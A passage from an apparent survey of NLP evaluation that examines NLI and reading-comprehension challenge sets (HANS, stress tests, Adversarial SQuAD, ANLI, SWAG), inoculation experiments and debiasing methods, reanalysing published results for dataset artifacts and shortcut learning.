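| Spelling errors | I have done what you asked. | I have disobeyed your ordets. | 51–68% |

Three of the tests add a statement that is always true. This can't change the correct label, since "P and true is true" holds in exactly the same situations as P.

Liu and colleagues inoculated ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA) against the stress tests, and two reading-comprehension models, BiDAF and QANet, against Adversarial SQuAD. The results differed greatly between sets:

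| Challenge set | Effect on the performance gap | Original test score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | 100 items closed over 90% of the gap for ESIM | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors, length mismatch | Little change | Stayed high |
| Numerical reasoning | 100 items closed the whole gap for ESIM, and 750 closed it for DA | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 400 items closed over 60% of the gap for BiDAF | Fell by 7% |

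They concluded that the word overlap and negation tests had exposed gaps in MNLI rather than an inability to handle meaning. An experiment by Naik and colleagues suggests another explanation. They retrained a simple neural network after adding a copy of every MNLI training item with "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis. Its score on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, almost as high as its score on ordinary items. But when they replaced the phrase in the test with "green is not red", it scored only 49%. (A stronger model retrained the same way scored about 50% with either phrase.) The simple network had learned to ignore one particular phrase. Inoculation can't detect this when every training and test item contains the same phrase.

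The negation test also has a problem that affects models without any such training. If "not" misled the models, they should have wrongly answered "contradiction" more often. Naik and colleagues found no increase in these errors, but did find that the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. The researchers suggest that the added words mattered mainly because they reduced the overlap between the two sentences. If so, the negation test measures much the same thing as the word overlap test.

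### Three rules that pass a test of numerical reasoning

The result for numerical reasoning made Liu and colleagues suspicious, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 50 or 100 examples. When they examined the 7,596 items, they found that three rules, applied in order, gave the right answer for 82% of them:

| Rule | Items covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
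| If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

None of these rules uses the numbers. The second one alone covers 35% of the items and is right for 95% of those.

The correlation comes from how Naik and colleagues' program made each kind of item. For an entailed hypothesis, it changed a number in the premise and put a phrase such as "less than" before it, so "350 pounds" became "less than 750 pounds". For a neutral item, it swapped the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair. For a contradiction, it was equally likely to change the number without adding a phrase or to add a phrase without changing the number, as in "less than 350 pounds".

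The position of the phrase therefore reveals the label of every item except the contradictions that contain a phrase, which look like entailed pairs. The three labels are equally frequent, and about half of the contradictions contain a phrase. A model that uses only its position should therefore be wrong on half of a third of the items, which gives an expected score of:

1 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6, or about 83%

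This is very close to the 82% that Liu and colleagues found. The one discrepancy is that the procedure puts the phrase in the hypothesis of entailed pairs, while their count has it in the premise. The premise and hypothesis may have been swapped in the data or in the count. The rules work equally well either way.

Models trained only on MNLI didn't benefit from this correlation. They scored below the 33% expected from random guessing, mostly because they answered "entailment" to hypotheses that repeated nearly every word of the premise. This mistake accounts for 78% of the errors that the test's best and worst models shared. The scores are therefore not a good measure of numerical reasoning, since the low ones before inoculation may reflect word overlap and the high ones afterward may reflect the position of a phrase.

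However, the models probably did reason badly about numbers. On *EQUATE*, a later set of tests about quantities (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), nine published NLI models did no better on average than always choosing the most frequent label.

When training on a few challenge items closes the gap but makes a model worse at the original task, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the set tests one narrow aspect of a skill. In this case, the model may have learned rules about "more than" that don't hold in MNLI.

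The antonym test has an even simpler correlation, because every item is a contradiction. A model that always answers "contradiction" gets a perfect score. Inoculation would teach a model to do this, so Liu and colleagues left the test out of their main experiments. HANS avoids the problem by including entailed items.

Some of the antonym labels are also doubtful, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always create a contradiction. When Naik and colleagues showed 100 of the pairs to three annotators, at least two agreed with the label for only 86. A careful reader could therefore score lower than a model that always answers "contradiction".

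### A distractor that always comes last

Distractors from AddSent, Jia and Liang's main procedure, always come last and use stock fake answers. To see whether training could make a model more resistant, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on ordinary SQuAD questions together with versions that had a distractor. They then tested it on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The scores are F1:

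| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary SQuAD plus distractors | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

The retrained model lost almost all its improvement when these two details changed. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Liu and colleagues think the distractor's position also explains why inoculation helped BiDAF.

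Wang and Bansal tried to remove both cues from the training data. Their version of the procedure, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position. For the fake answer, it picks a real answer to another SQuAD question of the same type, so a question about a person gets another person's name. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on three sets of data and tested it with the distractor in different places:

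| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random position | At start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Plus AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Plus AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was the more important cue. For the model trained on AddSent, moving the distractor to the start lowered the score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5. Wang and Bansal also trained a model on distractors that always came first. It scored 79.8 with the distractor at the start and 60.2 with it at the end. The model trained only on ordinary SQuAD scored 42.5 with the distractor at the end, so the model trained on distractors that came first must have learned something besides their position.

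The model trained on AddSentDiverse did about equally well in every position, so the remedy worked for the two known cues. But all of the distractors in these tests come from the same rules for turning a question into a statement, so the model could have done well by learning to recognise sentences of this kind.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested how much the position of the distractor contributes to inoculation. They fine-tuned a small ELECTRA model on items from Adversarial SQuAD, then tested it on the same set and on a version with the sentences of every paragraph shuffled. After inoculation with 700 random items, F1 rose from 71.0 to 81.3 on the original version but less than half as much on the shuffled one, from 69.1 to 73.9.

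Chen and Tanrikulu also tried inoculation with the 500 items on which the model's answers had varied most during training, which raised the two scores to 83.4 and 76.0. They see this as evidence that the benefits of inoculation don't depend on the distractor's position, but over 40% of the gain disappeared when the sentences were in a different order. The gains may also be too high, because the paper describes no separate test portion of the 1,787 items, so the model may have trained on some of the questions used to test it.

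### Training on HANS-like items

McCoy and colleagues did a similar experiment with HANS. They used its 30 templates to generate 30,000 new items, equal to about 8% of MNLI, and retrained their four models on MNLI plus these items. BERT and ESIM then scored at least 99% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%. Accuracy on MNLI rose slightly for BERT and ESIM, but fell by 3 points for SPINN and 6 for DA.

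The results for DA suggest that some of the templates give away their labels. DA ignores word order, yet after this training its accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence items rose from 2% to 74%, and it still got 98% of the entailed ones right. In one non-entailed template that McCoy and colleagues list, the premise is "The managers near the scientist resigned" and the hypothesis has one noun ("The scientist resigned"). In an entailed template, the premise is "The authors supported the judges in front of the doctor" and the hypothesis has two nouns ("The authors supported the judges"). The items are meant to test grammar, but a model could tell these two templates apart by counting the nouns in the hypothesis.

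DA also got every non-entailed constituent item right, but this is less suspicious because single words such as "if", "or" and "probably" legitimately determine the label of many of these items.

To see whether BERT had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues retrained it five times, each time leaving out six templates and testing BERT on those. The table shows BERT's accuracy on some of these constructions after training on MNLI alone and after training with the remaining HANS-like items:

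| Withheld construction | Non-entailed, MNLI only | Non-entailed, with other templates | Entailed, MNLI only | Entailed, with other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clauses, such as "who the tourists saw" | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Adverbs, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Clauses under verbs, such as "said" or "remembered" | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
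| Clauses under words such as "unless" or "because" | 49% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first three rows show successful transfer. BERT learned to reject most of the non-entailed items without rejecting many of the entailed ones, although it had trained on neither template. In the next two rows, it mostly just answered "non-entailment" more often. For clauses under words such as "unless" or "because", its average accuracy fell from about 75% to 52%, even though it got every non-entailed item right.

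The results for passives come from two separate runs. In the one described earlier, BERT trained only on non-entailed passives and then rejected the entailed ones too. In the other, McCoy and colleagues left out only the non-entailed passives, and BERT continued to get all of those wrong.

BERT didn't always learn such a link between a construction and a label. In another case, it trained on non-entailed items with "and", such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists", but not on similar entailed items. Its accuracy on those entailed items still rose from 77% to 100%.

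### Changing one feature at a time

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary inoculation can't show whether a model has learned a skill or just a dataset. They use the same procedure but make the inoculation items differ from the test items in one chosen way. A model that has learned the skill should still do well on the test items.

Rozen and colleagues tested BERT on two skills. One was understanding dative alternation, the choice between two ways of saying who receives something, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other was comparing numbers, as in inferring "There are more than 2 apples on the table" from "There are 3 apples on the table". They made templates from MNLI sentences and had crowdworkers suggest phrases to fill the slots, which produced about 91,000 dative items and 602,000 number items.

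The first experiments used ordinary inoculation, with the same kinds of sentences and numbers in training and testing. Before this training, BERT scored 40% on the number items and 51% on the dative items, where it answered "entailment" almost every time. Training on 4,000 dative items raised its accuracy on the dative contradictions from near zero to 90%. BERT needed about 10,000 number items to do well on numbers and was almost perfect after 100,000. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by about 2 points after the dative training and by up to 6.5 points after the number training.

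By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, BERT's success suggests that MNLI simply lacked suitable examples of both skills. Varying one feature at a time gave a different picture:

| Skill | Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dative alternation | Simple or complex sentences | Training on simple sentences worked less well for complex ones |
| Dative alternation | A different main verb | Little difference |
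| Numbers | Simple or complex sentences | A gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 items |
| Numbers | 30–49 in training, 60–79 or 200–299 in the test | Below 70% even after 20,000 items |

The last result contradicts the explanation that MNLI merely lacked examples. BERT did much better on new sentences with numbers from 30 to 49 than on the same templates with larger numbers. Rozen and colleagues suggest that it had mostly memorised which number was greater in each pair. This would have been feasible, since that range has only 400 ordered pairs and 20,000 items would include each about 50 times on average. They conclude that BERT is inherently weak at learning this skill.

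Rozen and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues only in part. Liu and colleagues also doubted that their models had learned to reason about numbers, and blamed the artifact in the stress test. Rozen and colleagues dispute the general inference that a closed gap means the original data were at fault. Their own conclusion also goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Training a model only on the numbers from 30 to 49 does little to make it learn a general rule, and they didn't test whether training on many separate ranges would help BERT with a new one.

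The dative items may contain a correlation of their own. Rozen and colleagues created the contradictions by deleting the second object, which gives hypotheses such as "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy." In the entailed versions, the allies lend some of their land, with or without a mention of Italy. A model could predict "contradiction" whenever the recipient is the only object, without using the premise. The correlation remains when the verb or sentence complexity changes, so BERT could pass both of those checks and still rely on it.

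## What does HANS leave out, and what happens when methods are judged by it?

After HANS exposed a weakness in NLI models, researchers began using it to judge debiasing methods, which are changes to training meant to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. But every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so the test covers only cases of complete word overlap. A method can also improve a model's accuracy on the non-entailed items just by making it answer "entailment" less often.

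### The other end of the overlap scale

Rajaee and colleagues measured overlap as a share of the hypothesis:

overlap = hypothesis words that also occur in the premise / all hypothesis words

Their test of MNLI-trained models on SNLI divides the items into seven groups, from complete overlap to none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with neutral and contradiction counted together as non-entailment:

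| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
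| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

HANS corresponds to the first row, where both models strongly prefer "entailment". As overlap falls, the preference reverses. With less than 20% overlap, BERT misclassified almost half of the entailed hypotheses but few of the non-entailed ones. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias and note that it covers a wider range of overlap than the bias HANS tests.

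One entailed item with little overlap has the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and the hypothesis "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game". A model will get this wrong if it relies on repeated words to predict entailment, but also if it can't match the synonyms, so difficulty could explain part of the reverse bias. Low overlap can also be legitimate evidence against entailment, because a hypothesis about a new subject usually doesn't follow from the premise. The case for a shortcut is therefore weaker here than for HANS, whose items are closely matched. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI contains some noisy examples, especially in its minority groups.

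### Three debiasing methods

Rajaee and colleagues tested three methods that other researchers had proposed:

- **Longer training** continues for 20 epochs instead of three, which gives the model more time to learn the exceptions to a shortcut.
- **Retraining on forgotten examples** is the further training on items that a simple model had failed to learn or had forgotten. The simple model averages word representations and ignores word order.
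- **Product of experts** trains the main model together with a weak model, which should pick up mostly superficial cues. The main model then has little to gain from learning those cues itself.

For product of experts, the combined prediction is:

y = softmax(log p_w + log p_m)

p_w and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models give to each label. Adding the logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and softmax rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 and each other label 0.05, while the main model gives each label one third. The combined probabilities are then 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If "entailment" is correct, the training loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.1, so the item changes the main model little. If "contradiction" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0, and the main model changes much more.

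The results below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs. WANLI is another NLI set, which GPT-3 wrote and crowdworkers filtered.

| Model and method | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, average | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT, longer training | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
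| BERT, forgotten examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 86.9 | 97.8 | 48.2 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa, forgotten examples | 85.6 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 73.4 |

All three methods raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items, and all except longer training also raised RoBERTa's. None reduced the reverse bias. On SNLI items with little overlap, the debiased models did about as well as the ordinary ones. Even the forgotten examples didn't help, although they include a larger share of entailed items with low overlap than MNLI does.

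### Better inference or a different preference?

Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS items by 32.9 points but lowered it on entailed items by 26.9, so its average accuracy rose by only 3 points. The share of HANS items that BERT labelled "entailment" fell from about 85% to 55%.

If BERT had switched some "entailment" answers at random, it would have switched the same share of the correct and incorrect ones. The loss of 26.9 points on the entailed items means that share was about 27%. Ordinary BERT wrongly answered "entailment" on 70.7% of the non-entailed items, so switching 27% of those answers would have gained it about 19 points there. Random switching therefore can't explain about 14 of the 32.9 points gained on the non-entailed items. These figures are rough because, with only three runs of each model, the 3-point rise in the average has a standard error of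 about 1.6 points.

The remaining 14 points don't have to come from better inference, because a model can change how often it answers "entailment" without switching answers at random. Suppose a model scores each item by how likely entailment seems and answers "entailment" above some threshold. If the threshold is very low, the model answers "entailment" on nearly every item and its average stays near 50%, even if its scores separate the two kinds of item well. Raising the threshold could then raise the average without any change in the scores.

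Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate the quality of such scores from the choice of threshold:

d′ = z(e) − z(f)

Here d′ is z(e) − z(f), where e and f are the shares of entailed and non-entailed items that the model labels "entailment", and z converts a share into the matching position on a normal curve. For ordinary BERT, d′ is 2.17 − 0.54, or about 1.6. With product of experts it is 0.57 − (−0.31), or about 0.9, which suggests that BERT became worse at telling entailed items from non-entailed ones. Retraining on forgotten examples gives about 1.5, close to ordinary BERT's value.

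These figures are rough because d′ assumes that the scores for each kind of item follow a normal curve of the same width, which may not be true of items built from HANS's templates. d′ is also sensitive to small errors when a share is close to 100%, as BERT's 98.5% is. A direct test would vary the threshold of an ordinary BERT until its accuracy on entailed items matched the debiased model's, then compare the two models on non-entailed items.

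Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on WANLI by 14.7 points, which is some evidence that the method did more than change how often BERT predicts each label. But there are no separate scores for each label, so such a change might explain this gain too.

Another experiment by Rajaee and colleagues shows how easily training changes which label BERT favors. They gave BERT NLI items as fill-in-the-blank sentences, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" standing for the three labels. Without any NLI training, it scored 57.5% on entailed HANS items and 53.1% on non-entailed ones. With 64 training examples, the scores were 99.4% and 1.1%. Balancing the examples for word overlap made the scores less one-sided, at 69.8% and 35.1%, but raised average accuracy only slightly, to about 52%. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, although BERT was so close to chance before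 fine-tuning that it may have been doing little inference at all.

### The choice of weak model

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) give clearer evidence that debiasing can improve inference. Their method multiplies a weak model's probabilities by a main model's in the same way. They compared several weak models, including one that reads only the hypothesis and one that uses hand-picked features such as word overlap, negation and sentence length. They also tried removing every training item that the weak model got right.

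The table gives BERT's F1 score for each label. F1 combines precision (the share of BERT's predictions of that label that are correct) with recall (the share of items with that label that BERT identifies). The last column comes from the stress test that adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers its word overlap with the premise.

| Training | MNLI accuracy | HANS lexical overlap, entailment | HANS lexical overlap, non-entailment | Stress test, entailment |
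|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 67.2 | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Hand-picked features as weak model | 81.7 | 77.4 | 70.9 | 15.0 |
| Hypothesis-only weak model | 84.3 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 27.5 |
| Items removed using hand-picked features | 51.7 | 10.0 | 66.0 | not given |

A model that always answers "non-entailment" gets an F1 of 66.7 for that label and 0 for the other. The model in the last row is close to this, so its gain on non-entailed items comes almost entirely from giving that answer more often. Using the hand-picked features as the weak model did improve the ability to tell the two labels apart. Both F1 scores rose, and they imply that accuracy on non-entailed items went from about 4% to 62%, while accuracy on entailed items fell only from about 99% to 87%.

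He and colleagues consider the hand-picked features the best choice for HANS overall because they brought the largest gains on subsequence and constituent items. But on the stress test, the resulting model was worse than ordinary BERT at recognising entailment. A method aimed at high overlap again did not help at lower overlap, though He and colleagues think the added phrases may also confuse models in other ways.

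The hypothesis-only model can't measure overlap because it never sees the premise, yet it produced the best scores on HANS's lexical overlap items. A higher HANS score therefore doesn't show which shortcut a method has weakened. Luck may also have contributed to the hypothesis-only result, because these scores vary a lot between training runs.

More recent results are mixed. In *UNMASK*, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap items from 9.5% to 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. Accuracy improved less on constituent items, reaching 29.0%, and on subsequence items, reaching 15.3%. *UNMASK* reports accuracy above 97% on entailed items for every method except LEACE, though the paper's overall score for product of experts implies about 95%. LEACE, which erases information about a chosen feature from a model's internal representations,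 lowered accuracy on entailed items to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa.

HANS remains a standard test for debiasing methods. *DBR* (2025), which tries to reduce models' reliance on shortcut words, reports better results than all the debiasing methods it was compared with, both on HANS and on the hard part of MNLI's development set.

### When a model switches to a hidden shortcut

Debiasing may also lead a model to replace a known shortcut with one that nobody is testing for. This is hard to check on real datasets because no one can list all their correlations. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore built six small tasks, each with two planted correlations. They debiased BERT against one and left the other hidden.

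In one task, BERT is given two sequences of ten numbers and predicts whether the first number of one is greater than the first number of the other. Two cues are irrelevant to this task. The known cue is a "1" or "2" somewhere in one of the sequences, and the hidden cue is a match between their last numbers or between their next-to-last numbers.

The researchers measured how often BERT's answer was the one that a cue pointed to. A value of 0.5 means that the cue had no influence, and 1 means that BERT always followed it. The table shows the values before and after product of experts, averaged over five runs, along with accuracy on items that contained neither cue:

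| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Check divisibility of sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.99 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Reason with "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 100% → 93.8% |
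| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Debiasing made BERT rely less on the known cue in all six tasks, so a challenge set for that cue would have shown six successes. But BERT also relied more on the hidden cue in every task, and it clearly improved only on synonyms and antonyms. It switched almost completely to the hidden cue on divisibility and pronouns, the hardest tasks of their kind, which it had not learned before debiasing.

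Reweighting, which makes training items with the known cue count for less, also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. A third method, confidence regularization, makes a model less confident on biased items. It increased this reliance in three tasks and slightly reduced it in the other three. Ravichander and colleagues found the same general pattern in DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model.

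These experiments show that switching can happen but don't measure how often it does in practice. Each task had only two cues, both artificial, whereas ordinary data may contain many weaker ones. Debiasing can also help when a model can learn the task. In a version of the number-comparison task with only the known cue, product of experts raised accuracy on cue-free items from 86.7% to 95.2%.

Testing methods on several sets at once makes a switch easier to notice. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) compared methods on a range of adversarial NLI sets and found none that made models more robust on all of them. Some methods, such as adding training pairs with the premise and hypothesis swapped, helped against several biases. Wu and colleagues later tested their filtered version of MNLI on this suite and report better results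 in every category than with ordinary MNLI.

### Training sets that amplify bias

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose a test that doesn't require researchers to name a shortcut in advance. They divide a dataset into "biased" items, which fit its common patterns, and "anti-biased" items, which go against them. They then train a model only on the biased items and test it only on the anti-biased ones. To do well, the model has to learn something from the biased items that also holds for the anti-biased ones.

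One way to divide the data is to group the training items into ten clusters, based on their internal representations in a RoBERTa-base model trained on the dataset. Items whose label differs from the most common one in their cluster count as anti-biased. Each test item joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour in the training set and is classified in the same way. Removing the anti-biased items from MNLI leaves 79% of the training data.

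Reif and Schwartz trained the larger RoBERTa-large on the full MNLI training set, on the biased part, and on a random part of the same size. They compared accuracy on their anti-biased test items with accuracy on HANS:

| Training data | Anti-biased: entailment | Anti-biased: neutral | Anti-biased: contradiction | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 51.4% | 75.5% | 77.8% | 99.8% | 56.5% |
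| Random part | 51.1% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 55.7% |
| Biased part | 45.1% | 48.9% | 57.6% | 99.8% | 2.9% |

Training on the random part gave nearly the same results as training on the full dataset, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the losses. Training on the biased part lowered accuracy on HANS only for the non-entailed items, from 56.5% to 2.9%, but on the anti-biased items it lowered accuracy for all three labels. This supports Reif and Schwartz's claim that their test captures a wider range of biases than HANS.

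PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with rearranged words, gave a similarly one-sided result. After training on the biased part of Quora Question Pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 95.6% on PAWS paraphrases and 4.9% on non-paraphrases. On the anti-biased Quora items, it scored 27.9% on duplicate questions and 33.0% on non-duplicates.

Anti-biased items may be unusual because they are mislabelled, which could lower every score on them. But mislabelled test items can't explain why accuracy fell when only the training data changed. The results are much harder to interpret than those from HANS, because the clusters don't come with names such as "word overlap" that would help identify what the model lacks.

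Debiasing methods did little in this setting. Two of them raised average accuracy on the anti-biased MNLI items from 50.5% to 50.7% and 51.4%, compared with 71.9% after training on all of MNLI. Returning about 20% of the anti-biased items to the training data closed roughly half the gap. This suggests that these methods need some exceptions to learn from. However, Rajaee and colleagues found that removing only the exceptions to the overlap pattern from the forgotten examples made little difference.

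### Do different tests favour the same methods?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that tests of debiasing often rank methods in different orders, so it matters more which test researchers use. They compared published results for 22 methods, scoring each by its accuracy on the group of items where it did worst. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, was the second worst on NICO++, another image set, and scores on the two sets were negatively correlated.

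Bell and colleagues argue that a useful test should meet three requirements. Ordinary training should produce unequal results across groups, different methods should get different scores, and similar tests should favour similar methods. To decide which tests are similar, they measure how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty:

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

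Both probabilities are for the worst group in the test data. Training for the reweighted model puts more weight on small groups, which discourages the model from using the correlation. A high K means this reweighting helps a lot, so the correlation must be an important source of difficulty.

MNLI, used as a test of spurious correlations, met the first two requirements but failed the third. That failure is weak evidence because most of the other sets contain images and, as Bell and colleagues note, K isn't comparable between image and language models. Their study didn't include HANS, so it doesn't show whether HANS ranks methods differently from other language tests.

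They recommend choosing a method using the test whose K is closest to that of the problem at hand. For six of eight datasets, the method chosen this way was more accurate than the one with the best average over all tests.

### What HANS was designed to do

HANS still works as a diagnosis of the three heuristics. McCoy and colleagues describe it as a test of "specific hypotheses about invalid heuristics", and the reverse bias lies outside those hypotheses. A higher HANS score therefore doesn't prove that a model has become robust in general.

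McCoy and colleagues are partly responsible for the wider use, since they also recommended HANS for "motivating and measuring progress". But they reported entailed and non-entailed items separately, and later users can do the same to see when a gain on one label comes with a loss on the other. Rajaee and colleagues propose a companion set for low overlap. Entailed items in such a set would reveal whether a model had improved on HANS only by rejecting more hypotheses.

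## What happens when a set is built to defeat a particular model?

McCoy and colleagues started from a suspicion about word overlap and built HANS to test it. Researchers can also start from a model and keep the items it gets wrong. The result is an adversarial set, and the model used to select the items is the adversary model. This method doesn't require a theory of how models go wrong, but the resulting test depends on one model's weaknesses and may include items where the answer key is wrong rather than the model.

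### Writing until the model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had crowdworkers write NLI items while a model tried to answer them. The resulting dataset, ANLI, comes from three rounds of the same procedure:

1. **Write.** A worker receives a premise, usually a short passage, and a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might mislead the model.
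2. **Try again.** The model answers immediately, and the worker sees the probability it gives each label. If the answer is right, the worker writes another hypothesis, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. **Check.** When the model gets an item wrong, two other people judge the label, and a third breaks any tie.
4. **Retrain.** Confirmed failures supply the development and test sets. The training set also includes items that the model got right. The researchers train a new model on the larger collection and begin the next round.

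In one item, the premise is that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment", but the correct label is "contradiction".

In the first round, the adversary was a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model, on the same two datasets plus data from the earlier rounds and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They tested each attempt on a randomly chosen copy so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of just one.

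The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MNLI and on each round's test set, where random guessing would score about 33%:

| Model and training data | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MNLI | 86.7 | 0.0 (adversary) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT: the same plus round 1 | 86.3 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa: the same plus FEVER and round 1 | 90.9 | 68.7 | 19.3 (adversary) | 22.0 |
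| BERT: the same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 86.3 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa: the same plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 91.0 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (adversary) |

The score in the first row had to be zero, because the round 1 test set contains only items that this model got wrong. RoBERTa's scores on its own rounds are above zero because those rounds used several copies of it. They are still well below chance, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that the writers found weaknesses shared by models of this kind.

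The results for rounds 2 and 3 are misleading as a comparison of BERT with RoBERTa. RoBERTa is more accurate on MNLI, but BERT scores about 13 points higher on each test set collected against RoBERTa. BERT's scores on these sets are no better than guessing, and RoBERTa's are lower because the procedure selected items that RoBERTa got wrong.

ANLI also has a correlation between the wording of its hypotheses and their labels. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all their data but showed it only the hypotheses, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. With the premises as well, it scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%. The premises added less than three points in each of the last two rounds, so the wording of the hypotheses could account for most of what RoBERTa gained over chance there. Nie and colleagues conclude instead that the test items are too hard for current models to do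 better than a hypothesis-only one. Both explanations may be true. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance on ANLI, so the cues it learned from those datasets didn't help, but training on ANLI taught the model new ones.

### SWAG and the limits of a weak adversary

An algorithm can also do the selecting. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used one to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The correct ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and a wrong one is "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

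The right endings mostly come from real video captions. For the wrong ones, a language model generated 1,023 candidates per question, and a procedure called adversarial filtering chose among them. It trained a group of filter models on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones. In the remaining 20%, it replaced wrong endings that the filters easily classified as generated with candidates they were more likely to classify as real. It then split the questions again at random and repeated the process until the filters' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to near chance. Finally, crowdworkers checked the endings, which removed nonsense as well as wrong endings that made sense.

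The filters were four small models that used features such as sentence length and common words to detect differences in style. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

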